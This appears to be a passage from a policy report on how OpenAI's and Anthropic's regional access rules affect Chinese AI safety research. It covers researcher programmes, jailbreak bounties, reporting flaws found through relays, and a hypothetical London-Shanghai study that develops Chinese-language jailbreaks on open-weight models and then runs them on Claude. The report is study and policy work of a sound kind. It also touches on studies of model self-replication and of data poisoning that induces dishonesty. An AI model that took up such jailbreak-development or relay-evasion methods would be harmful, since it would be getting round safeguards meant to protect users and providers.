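The delays were also short. Liu and colleagues stopped testing on 31 January 2026, 51 days after the date in the name of their GPT-5.2 version, and published 15 days later. In June, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* reported on a six-month-old Gemini model, but it also used GPT-5.4, so the age of the models it tested doesn't show that its team lacked newer ones. Without similar dates for comparable groups in Europe or America, it is impossible to tell whether official access would have made the Chinese groups faster.

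This evidence ends in June 2026, so it cannot show whether Chinese groups managed to test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which came out as the providers were tightening their checks.

### Do open-weight models take their place?

The two February surveys include both open-weight and closed models. Four of the five Western models in the Shanghai report are closed, as are ten of the twelve in the Beijing survey. Liu and colleagues included both kinds to compare the risks of different ways of releasing a model, so the number of open-weight models in their study isn't a sign of lost access.

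Some experiments require access to a model's weights. For example, Fudan University's 2024 self-replication study ran open-weight models. A model can copy itself only if it can reach its own weights, and outside researchers cannot arrange that for a closed model. This would be reason enough for Fudan's choice even with unlimited API access to Claude and GPT. There is no evidence that the restrictions influenced the researchers.

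Questionnaires can include closed models, as the Beijing survey did by describing scenarios and asking what the model would do. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to every question about self-replication, and Grok-4 to none. These answers show a model's stated behavior, while an experiment like Fudan's tests whether the model can carry out that behavior.

Other experiments require training the model. Liu and colleagues report that making 1% to 5% of a model's training data misleading was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects. Ordinary API customers in any country cannot retrain Claude this way because Anthropic's API doesn't offer such training, though Amazon's cloud service has had a preview version for some Claude models.

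When a group uses an open-weight model because it can't reach a closed one, the results may not carry over to the closed model. Tong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an average unsafe-answer rate of 10.5% across their benchmark, but on the catastrophic-risk scenarios Qwen's rate was about three times Claude's. A Beijing laboratory that tested Qwen in place of Claude would therefore greatly overestimate Claude's rate of unsafe answers in the most dangerous category.

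### What the papers report about access

The effect on reporting is harder to judge. The models section of the Shanghai report gives each model's name, developer and size, and whether it is open or closed, but no endpoint for the closed ones. The experimental setup in the Beijing survey lists the models and the judge, but not how they were accessed.

This is not evidence that either team broke a provider's terms. A partner in a supported country could have run the calls, the provider could have agreed to the study, or, for Gemini, the team could have used Google's business cloud. European and American papers often give only a model's name too, and readers assume the researchers used the official API. To show that the restrictions make Chinese researchers less open about access, someone would have to compare how often Chinese papers and European and American papers name the endpoint they used.

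The omission makes the results harder to check. The Shanghai team gives a dated version name for GPT-5.2 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Beijing team gives one for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.2. Even a dated name identifies only the version the team requested, not the server that responded.

### Can a researcher in China get permission?

Both companies support outside safety research, but a laboratory in Shanghai would not qualify for OpenAI's program. According to the company's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, selected researchers get up to $1,000 in API credits to study risks and the responsible use of AI, and applicants "must be based in countries supported by our API". The credits stay with the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves from Toronto to Shanghai would lose them and could not apply again from there.

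Anthropic offers similar credits for work on AI safety and alignment, but its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) states that the company cannot provide API access to researchers in unsupported countries. The programme therefore makes official access cheaper only for people who already qualify for it.

Other programmes use different tests:

- OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a faculty or postdoctoral post at an eligible institution in a supported country. Applications for the latest round opened on 23 November 2026.
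- The August 2026 rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme exclude legal residents of China by name. A Chinese citizen settled in Canada could probably apply, but a Shanghai professor spending a term in London probably could not.
- OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program terms* exclude residents and nationals of countries under a US embargo. This usually means broad embargoes such as the one on Cuba. The United States has only an arms embargo on China, so the clause may not exclude Chinese applicants.

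Even researchers accepted into either company's main researcher programme must follow its usage policy when red-teaming its models, and Anthropic warns that it will act against accounts that send too many rule-breaking prompts. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. This exemption covers what they may ask Claude, but Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that it also lifts the regional ban.

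A China-based group would therefore need an individual agreement, and neither researcher programme offers a way to apply for one.

### Bounties and limited releases

Both companies also pay outsiders who find weaknesses. The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's announcements of its broader safety bounty (March 2026) and its biology bounty (July 2026).

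| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Application, invitation, Claude developer account, non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Application, existing ChatGPT account, non-disclosure agreement |
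| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, ways around account controls; no jailbreaks | Not stated | Application |

None of the three programme descriptions restricts participants by country, but researchers in China may still be excluded. The two jailbreak bounties require an account with the provider, which someone in Shanghai can't open without breaking the provider's regional rule. Anthropic gives participants free use of a test version of its latest model, but they reach it through the same developer account. Either company could make an exception, though neither description mentions one.

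A Chinese citizen working for a university in Canada is in a better position because she can hold the necessary account, but she would still have to accept limits on what she can publish. Anthropic's participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. The non-disclosure agreement for the earlier round described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, answers and findings. She could not send the attacks to colleagues in Beijing.

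OpenAI's safety bounty covers methods for evading account suspensions and bans, and for manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account. A researcher who studies relay services might well come across such methods. OpenAI does not specify whether a method for bypassing its regional block would qualify for the bounty.

Limited releases of models with strong hacking abilities are probably even harder to join. Anthropic gives unreleased models only to a small number of partners for testing, and its researcher programme does not provide access to them. Its regional policy would exclude a Chinese laboratory in any case, and OpenAI's ID check could be a similar obstacle. It is unconfirmed whether either company has ever admitted a China-based tester to a limited release.

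### Reporting a flaw after using a forbidden route

A researcher in Beijing who finds a universal jailbreak for Claude through a relay can probably report it to Anthropic, even though she was not allowed to use the model. Anthropic's *Public vulnerability reporting* describes a public form that accepts universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The form's instructions don't mention an account or a supported location.

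It is less clear whether she can do so safely. Under its policy on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, Anthropic generally presumes that testers acted in good faith if they tested only to find and report a flaw, and avoided damaging systems, disrupting the service or violating other people's privacy. She may have met all these conditions and still have broken the regional rule, so it is unclear whether the presumption would protect her. Her report might also help Anthropic find and close the accounts she used.

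OpenAI's legal protection for researchers may also not cover testers who used a forbidden route. In July 2024, its rules on the reporting platform Bugcrowd offered that protection only for research on model flaws that followed its policy. OpenAI directed researchers to a feedback form and invited them to email papers on model safety. The rules may have changed since.

A report like this can be useful even if the researcher is unsure which model she reached. Anthropic can run her prompts on the real Claude and find out within minutes whether they work. A claim that an attack succeeds 25% of the time would be harder to check, because Anthropic would have to repeat the whole study.

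A China-based researcher can also avoid the legal risk by developing the attack on an open-weight model. Attacks that work on one model sometimes work on others, so she could send Anthropic the prompts and suggest testing them on Claude. This would not break any regional rule, but she would depend on Anthropic to tell her the result.

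## What joint Chinese-Western studies lose

A China-based researcher who cannot open an official account can still work with someone abroad who has one. The partner sends the prompts through the official API, so both know which model answered and neither has to rely on a relay. But the partner then has to decide how much of the answers to send back to the researcher who wrote the prompts.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a joint Chinese-Western safety study losing time or results because of the access restrictions. Joint teams from 2025 or 2026 also do not appear to have explained publicly who queried the closed models, on whose account, and how the results moved between partners. Public testimony from researchers on either side is lacking too, so the likely losses have to be worked out from how such a study would run.

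Suppose a team in Shanghai and a team in London want to know how well Western models resist jailbreaks written in Chinese. The Shanghai team writes the attacks because its members know the slang, puns and euphemisms that people use online in China. The London team runs them on Claude and GPT models.

### Choosing the models

The London team can test almost any model, since it has official access to the closed models and can download Qwen or DeepSeek. The Shanghai team can run only the open-weight models and Chinese services. The results would be hard to compare if the London team tested Western models and the Shanghai team tested Chinese ones, though that would be a natural way to divide the work.

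Suppose the attacks succeed 30% of the time on Qwen in Shanghai and 20% of the time on Claude in London. The gap could come from the models, or from differences in temperature, system instructions or the model that judges the answers. Both teams could check by running the same open-weight model as a control. If attacks on the control succeed 26% of the time in Shanghai and 20% of the time in London, differences in set-up may explain 6 of the 10 points.

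Having the London team run every model would be cleaner, but the Shanghai team would then depend on London even for tests of Qwen, which it could have run itself. The two teams might also drop the closed models to keep the project simple, and readers of the finished paper could not tell that the teams had wanted to include them.

### Adapting the attacks

Unequal access delays a team most when it has to revise an attack after each answer. With direct access, one round of revision might take ten minutes, so an attack that needs 20 rounds takes 200 minutes. If colleagues in London run the prompts once a day and return the answers overnight, it takes 20 working days.

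The delay applies to each round, so it matters less when the team develops several attacks at once. Ten attacks of 20 rounds each would take 2,000 minutes with direct access, or a little over four eight-hour days. They would still take 20 working days through London, because the Shanghai team could revise all ten each day.

Better planning can recover some of this time. In winter, 9 am in London is 5 pm in Shanghai. If the teams hold an hour-long call then each day and complete six rounds per call, 20 rounds take four days. The Shanghai team could also send many variants at once. If each variant has an independent 10% chance of improving on the current attack, a batch of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that does.

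Batches of prompts work best when the team already knows what to vary. They are less useful when a result is unexpected, such as a model refusing a request in formal Chinese but answering it in dialect. A researcher with direct access could follow that up within minutes. Batching most slows research on attacks that build up over a long conversation, because each message depends on the model's last reply. At one message per working day, a 20-message conversation takes four weeks.

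A slow study also gives the provider more time to change its safety filters. If an attack fails on the third day and succeeds on the eighteenth, the attack may have improved or the filters may have weakened. The London team can check by rerunning the early prompts on the last day.

### Checking the results and sharing the logs

The Shanghai authors would put their names on results they could not reproduce. They could rescore the saved answers, check the model name, date and settings recorded with each call, and hide duplicate prompts in the batch to see whether the London team treated them consistently. These checks would catch scoring mistakes. But if the London team's script cut off the end of every long prompt, the Shanghai team would not notice unless the London team had saved each request exactly as sent.

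A third team with official access, perhaps in Toronto, could repeat a sample. Suppose 25% of the attacks succeeded originally and the Toronto team reruns 200 of them, comparing its results with London's for the same 200. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200] ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The check would probably reveal an error of 15 points but could easily miss one of 5.

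The Shanghai team needs to see the answers as well as the scores to revise an attack, because a score of zero doesn't show why the attack failed. The model might have recognised the request and refused, misunderstood a pun, or complied with something harmless. In the first case the attack needs a better disguise, in the second a clearer pun, and in the third a more direct request.

Full logs carry the risks described earlier, since they may contain working attacks, harmful instructions and text that a developer could use for training. The London team could remove the dangerous details, keep the opening of each answer and note how far the model complied. To do this well, the team would need a fluent Chinese reader. That person might also be able to revise the attacks without waiting for the Shanghai team, which would then contribute only the first draft.

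### After publication

Reviewers often ask for another experiment, such as a test on a newer model. In a joint study by teams in London and Shanghai, only the London team could run it. If the London researcher who held the account changed jobs, or the provider suspended the account, the Shanghai researchers could not provide the new results, even if they had designed the attacks and done the analysis.

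Other groups in China could repeat the parts of the study that used open-weight models. For Claude and GPT, they would need a foreign partner of their own or a relay they had checked against reference answers from the official endpoint. A group in Canada could rerun the published prompts. The study would therefore receive less scrutiny in China, where more researchers could judge whether the Chinese attacks were realistic.

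### May the London team run the prompts?

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms directly address whether a customer may run prompts written by a co-author in an unsupported region. The answer probably depends on how much control the co-author has over the account.

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, customers and their end users "may not access or offer access to the Services" outside supported countries. An end user is anyone who uses the customer's account or an application the customer has built on the API. If a researcher in Shanghai emails prompts to a colleague in London, who decides which to run, only the colleague is using the service. If a London server instead forwards the Shanghai team's prompts automatically, the Shanghai team is using an application built on the API, and the London team is offering access.

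The agreement's clause on trade controls is broader than its regional clause. It forbids customers to use the services "for the benefit of" anyone on the Entity List or another restricted-party list. The regional clause has no such wording, which suggests that the London researchers may run prompts that benefit a Shanghai university that isn't on one of these lists. If the university is on the Entity List, running its prompts could break the agreement even if nobody in Shanghai uses the account.

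Anthropic's Commercial Terms require the customer "and its Users" to follow the regional policy, and define users as the customer's own customers and end users. A co-author who suggests prompts does not clearly fit that definition, but someone who sends them through London's server probably does. The table applies both companies' rules to five arrangements, assuming the Shanghai university is not on a restricted list.

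| Arrangement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| London reviews emailed prompts and runs them | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, but no clause settles it |
| London's server forwards Shanghai's prompts automatically | Probably barred | Probably barred |
| A Shanghai researcher controls a London computer remotely | Barred | Barred |
| London gives Shanghai its API key | Barred | Barred |
| A Shanghai researcher visits London and uses the account there | Probably allowed with her own login | Barred because of her employer |

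The last row shows that a short visit is a useful option for GPT models. OpenAI's definition of end users can include consultants, students and anyone else the customer authorises, so the London team could give the visitor a login and she could complete her 20 rounds in an afternoon. To use Claude, she would have to sit beside a colleague who decided what to send, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would accept even that.

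Sharing the API key would be the riskiest choice. OpenAI's agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but it doesn't protect a customer that breaks the ban on transferring keys.

The London researchers may need permission to run the attacks, whoever wrote them, because the same clause in OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Read literally, this covers many jailbreak studies, including those with no foreign partner.

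Both companies let the customer own the model's answers, so the London partner can normally share them. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same ownership clause in OpenAI's business terms in August 2026. But Anthropic's customers also may not "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model on Claude. If the Shanghai partner belongs to a laboratory that develops its own models, the London partner would be wise to get a written promise that nobody will train a model on the logs.

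The London team could still lose its account. A sudden run of thousands of jailbreak prompts in Chinese could look like indirect use from China, which Anthropic has been trying harder to detect. The team should therefore describe the project to the provider and get written approval before sending the first prompt.

### Documented and plausible losses

The only documented losses are official access and, on some relays, accurate results. The hypothetical study's extra weeks, weaker checks and dropped models are plausible consequences, but nobody appears to have measured them in a real joint project.

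Cooperation in general has not stopped. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, published in April 2025, described ongoing international cooperation in AI development, including between the United States and China. The paper came out after OpenAI's block but before Anthropic's ownership rule, so it cannot show what the ownership rule changed.

Joint safety projects could also be rare because of obstacles that API access would not remove. Researchers may be unable to get visas or joint funding, and a university's lawyers may advise against any project with a Chinese partner over concerns about export law. Some researchers may fear criticism at home for working with a rival country.

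Researchers could try to separate the causes by comparing joint safety studies that need a closed model with those that need only open-weight models. If the number of closed-model studies fell after September 2025 while the others held steady, the access rules would be a likely cause. If both fell together, politics or funding would be a better explanation. Journals could make the comparison easier by asking authors to state who ran the queries and on which service.

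### Substitutes for direct access

Each substitute gives up something different, so the best choice depends on what the study is trying to measure.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses | Remaining security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western partner runs the queries | Official endpoint, known version, joint design | Quick revision; independent checks by the Chinese team | Logs sent to China may contain working attacks |
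| Neutral evaluator in a third country | Same conditions for every model; results that neither team controls | Quick revision; time and money for the evaluator's work | The evaluator holds attacks from both sides |
| Supervised access to a fixed test set | The Chinese team sees the real model's answers | Freedom to try new attacks | Researchers may copy answers; low for harmless topics |
| Shared test set, run separately | Each team works at its own pace and keeps its logs | Closed-model results from the Chinese team; comparability if settings differ | The test set may leak, and developers may train on it |
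| Open-weight models only | Quick revision, repeatability, access to the model's inner workings | Knowledge of how closed models behave | Attacks may also work on closed models |

A study that measures how often known attacks succeed loses little when the Western partner runs the queries. The Shanghai team can finish its 2,000 prompts, send them once and wait a day for the results. The arrangement works poorly for discovering new attacks, because the prompts depend on earlier answers. It also requires the partner to have access, and a US order like that of June 2026, which covered foreign nationals everywhere, would have cut off the London partner too.

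A neutral evaluator, such as a testing institute in Singapore, would help most when the two sides do not trust each other's results. A Chinese developer, for example, might dismiss a London team's finding that its model is easier to jailbreak than Claude. The evaluator could run both models on the same prompts and publish the settings. Its own staff would have to run the tests, because letting researchers in Shanghai query Claude through a website would raise the same contractual problem as the London team's automatic server.

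Supervised access needs the provider's consent if the Chinese researchers send the prompts themselves. The provider could approve 500 questions in advance and reject everything else. It could also cut each answer off after 50 tokens, which would remove most of the long reasoning that makes answers useful for distillation. Fifty tokens would be enough to identify many outright refusals. But a model sometimes begins with a warning and then complies, and the researchers would see only the warning.

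The two teams can avoid exchanging logs by running a shared test set separately, but the Shanghai team still gets no results from Claude. This approach works best for questions about methods, such as whether two teams using the same instructions reach the same score. Both teams would need to include an open-weight control model, as in the earlier example, and keep some questions private in case the rest leak.

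Open-weight models are a good place to start even when Claude is the target. The Shanghai team could complete the first 15 rounds on Qwen in a morning and leave only the last five to London, which would cut the study from four weeks to about one. This saves time only if the attack also works on Claude, and an attack closely fitted to Qwen's weaknesses may not. Sending London a few early versions as well as the final one would reveal this sooner.

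For most joint red-teaming, the best available option seems to be a combination of the two. The Chinese team develops attacks on open-weight models, and the Western partner runs them on the closed model during a shared hour each day. This keeps both teams involved and does not require any provider to change its regional rule, but the Chinese team still cannot check the most important results for itself.

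### Should providers exempt safety research?

An exemption would let approved researchers in China use closed models for approved studies, so they would have less reason to use relays. The provider, instead of a relay's operator, would see their attacks and could fix the flaws the attacks exposed.

The provider would also get help with its safety work. When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, it also called for rigorous evaluation of AI models' national security capabilities, including those that US adversaries could exploit. People who live and work in China may notice attacks that a team in San Francisco would miss. Chinese developers and officials may also take a warning about frontier models more seriously if a Chinese team has tested it.

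Anthropic could argue that it does not need researchers in China to get Chinese-language attacks, because fluent speakers live in Canada, Taiwan and Singapore, and the published rules do not exclude them for their nationality. This argument is strong for attacks that use ordinary translation and slang, but weaker for those that depend on recent online culture in China. Recruiting speakers elsewhere also does not give Chinese institutions an independent way to check Anthropic's claims.

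The security case against an exemption is that a vetted researcher could still face the legal compulsion that Anthropic cites. Her colleagues may also include people who train models and would want the model's answers she has saved. Distillers have already exploited accounts meant for education and security research, and they could also pose as exempt researchers.

If the London team in a joint study returns complete logs, the Shanghai team gets the same successful attacks it would have found with its own account, and the Chinese state could demand those logs either way. Direct access would add risk by removing the London team, which limits the volume of requests and includes someone outside the reach of Chinese law who can refuse a suspicious one. Supporters of an exemption therefore have to show that a provider's monitoring could do this job as well as a human partner, while opponents have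 to explain why they would allow the London team to return full logs at all.

The risks of joint studies are likely to vary by subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses four technical safety areas separately against four risks of cooperation. This makes more sense than applying a single rule to everything called safety research. A study of whether Claude refuses harmless medical questions in Chinese carries much less risk than a search for prompts that extract instructions for a cyberattack.

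A narrow exemption for low-risk studies seems justified. The provider could name the team, cap its API calls, and exclude institutions that also train large models. The exclusion would rule out some of China's best-equipped safety groups, including any at model developers, though these groups could still work through a Western partner.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI could make an exception for one customer without changing its public terms, because its order forms take priority over its standard agreement. OpenAI would also have to give the researchers written permission to describe the arrangement, because its agreement bars either side from making public statements about their relationship without it. Otherwise, the researchers might be unable to explain in a paper how they got access.

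The cost of vetting such small customers may be a bigger obstacle than contract law. A neutral institute could do some of the vetting for several providers, but no company has publicly offered such an arrangement.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but there is no public evidence that they have discussed researchers' access to models. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel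 the following day.

In remarks prepared for a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help Chinese and American testers agree on how to measure a risk, but it would not require either side to let the other test its models, since officials can compare methods without sharing an account.

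Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A jailbreak that a university team found in a laboratory would probably not meet either threshold.

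Triolo also thought the channel would need technical staff, who might work at existing AI safety institutions. If the governments appoint them, those staff could eventually arrange a joint test or warn the other side about a serious flaw. Both countries would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other about them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the US government had stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology. None of the commitments reported from the September and November meetings would give a researcher in Shanghai an API account or protect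 a partner in London who ran prompts for her.
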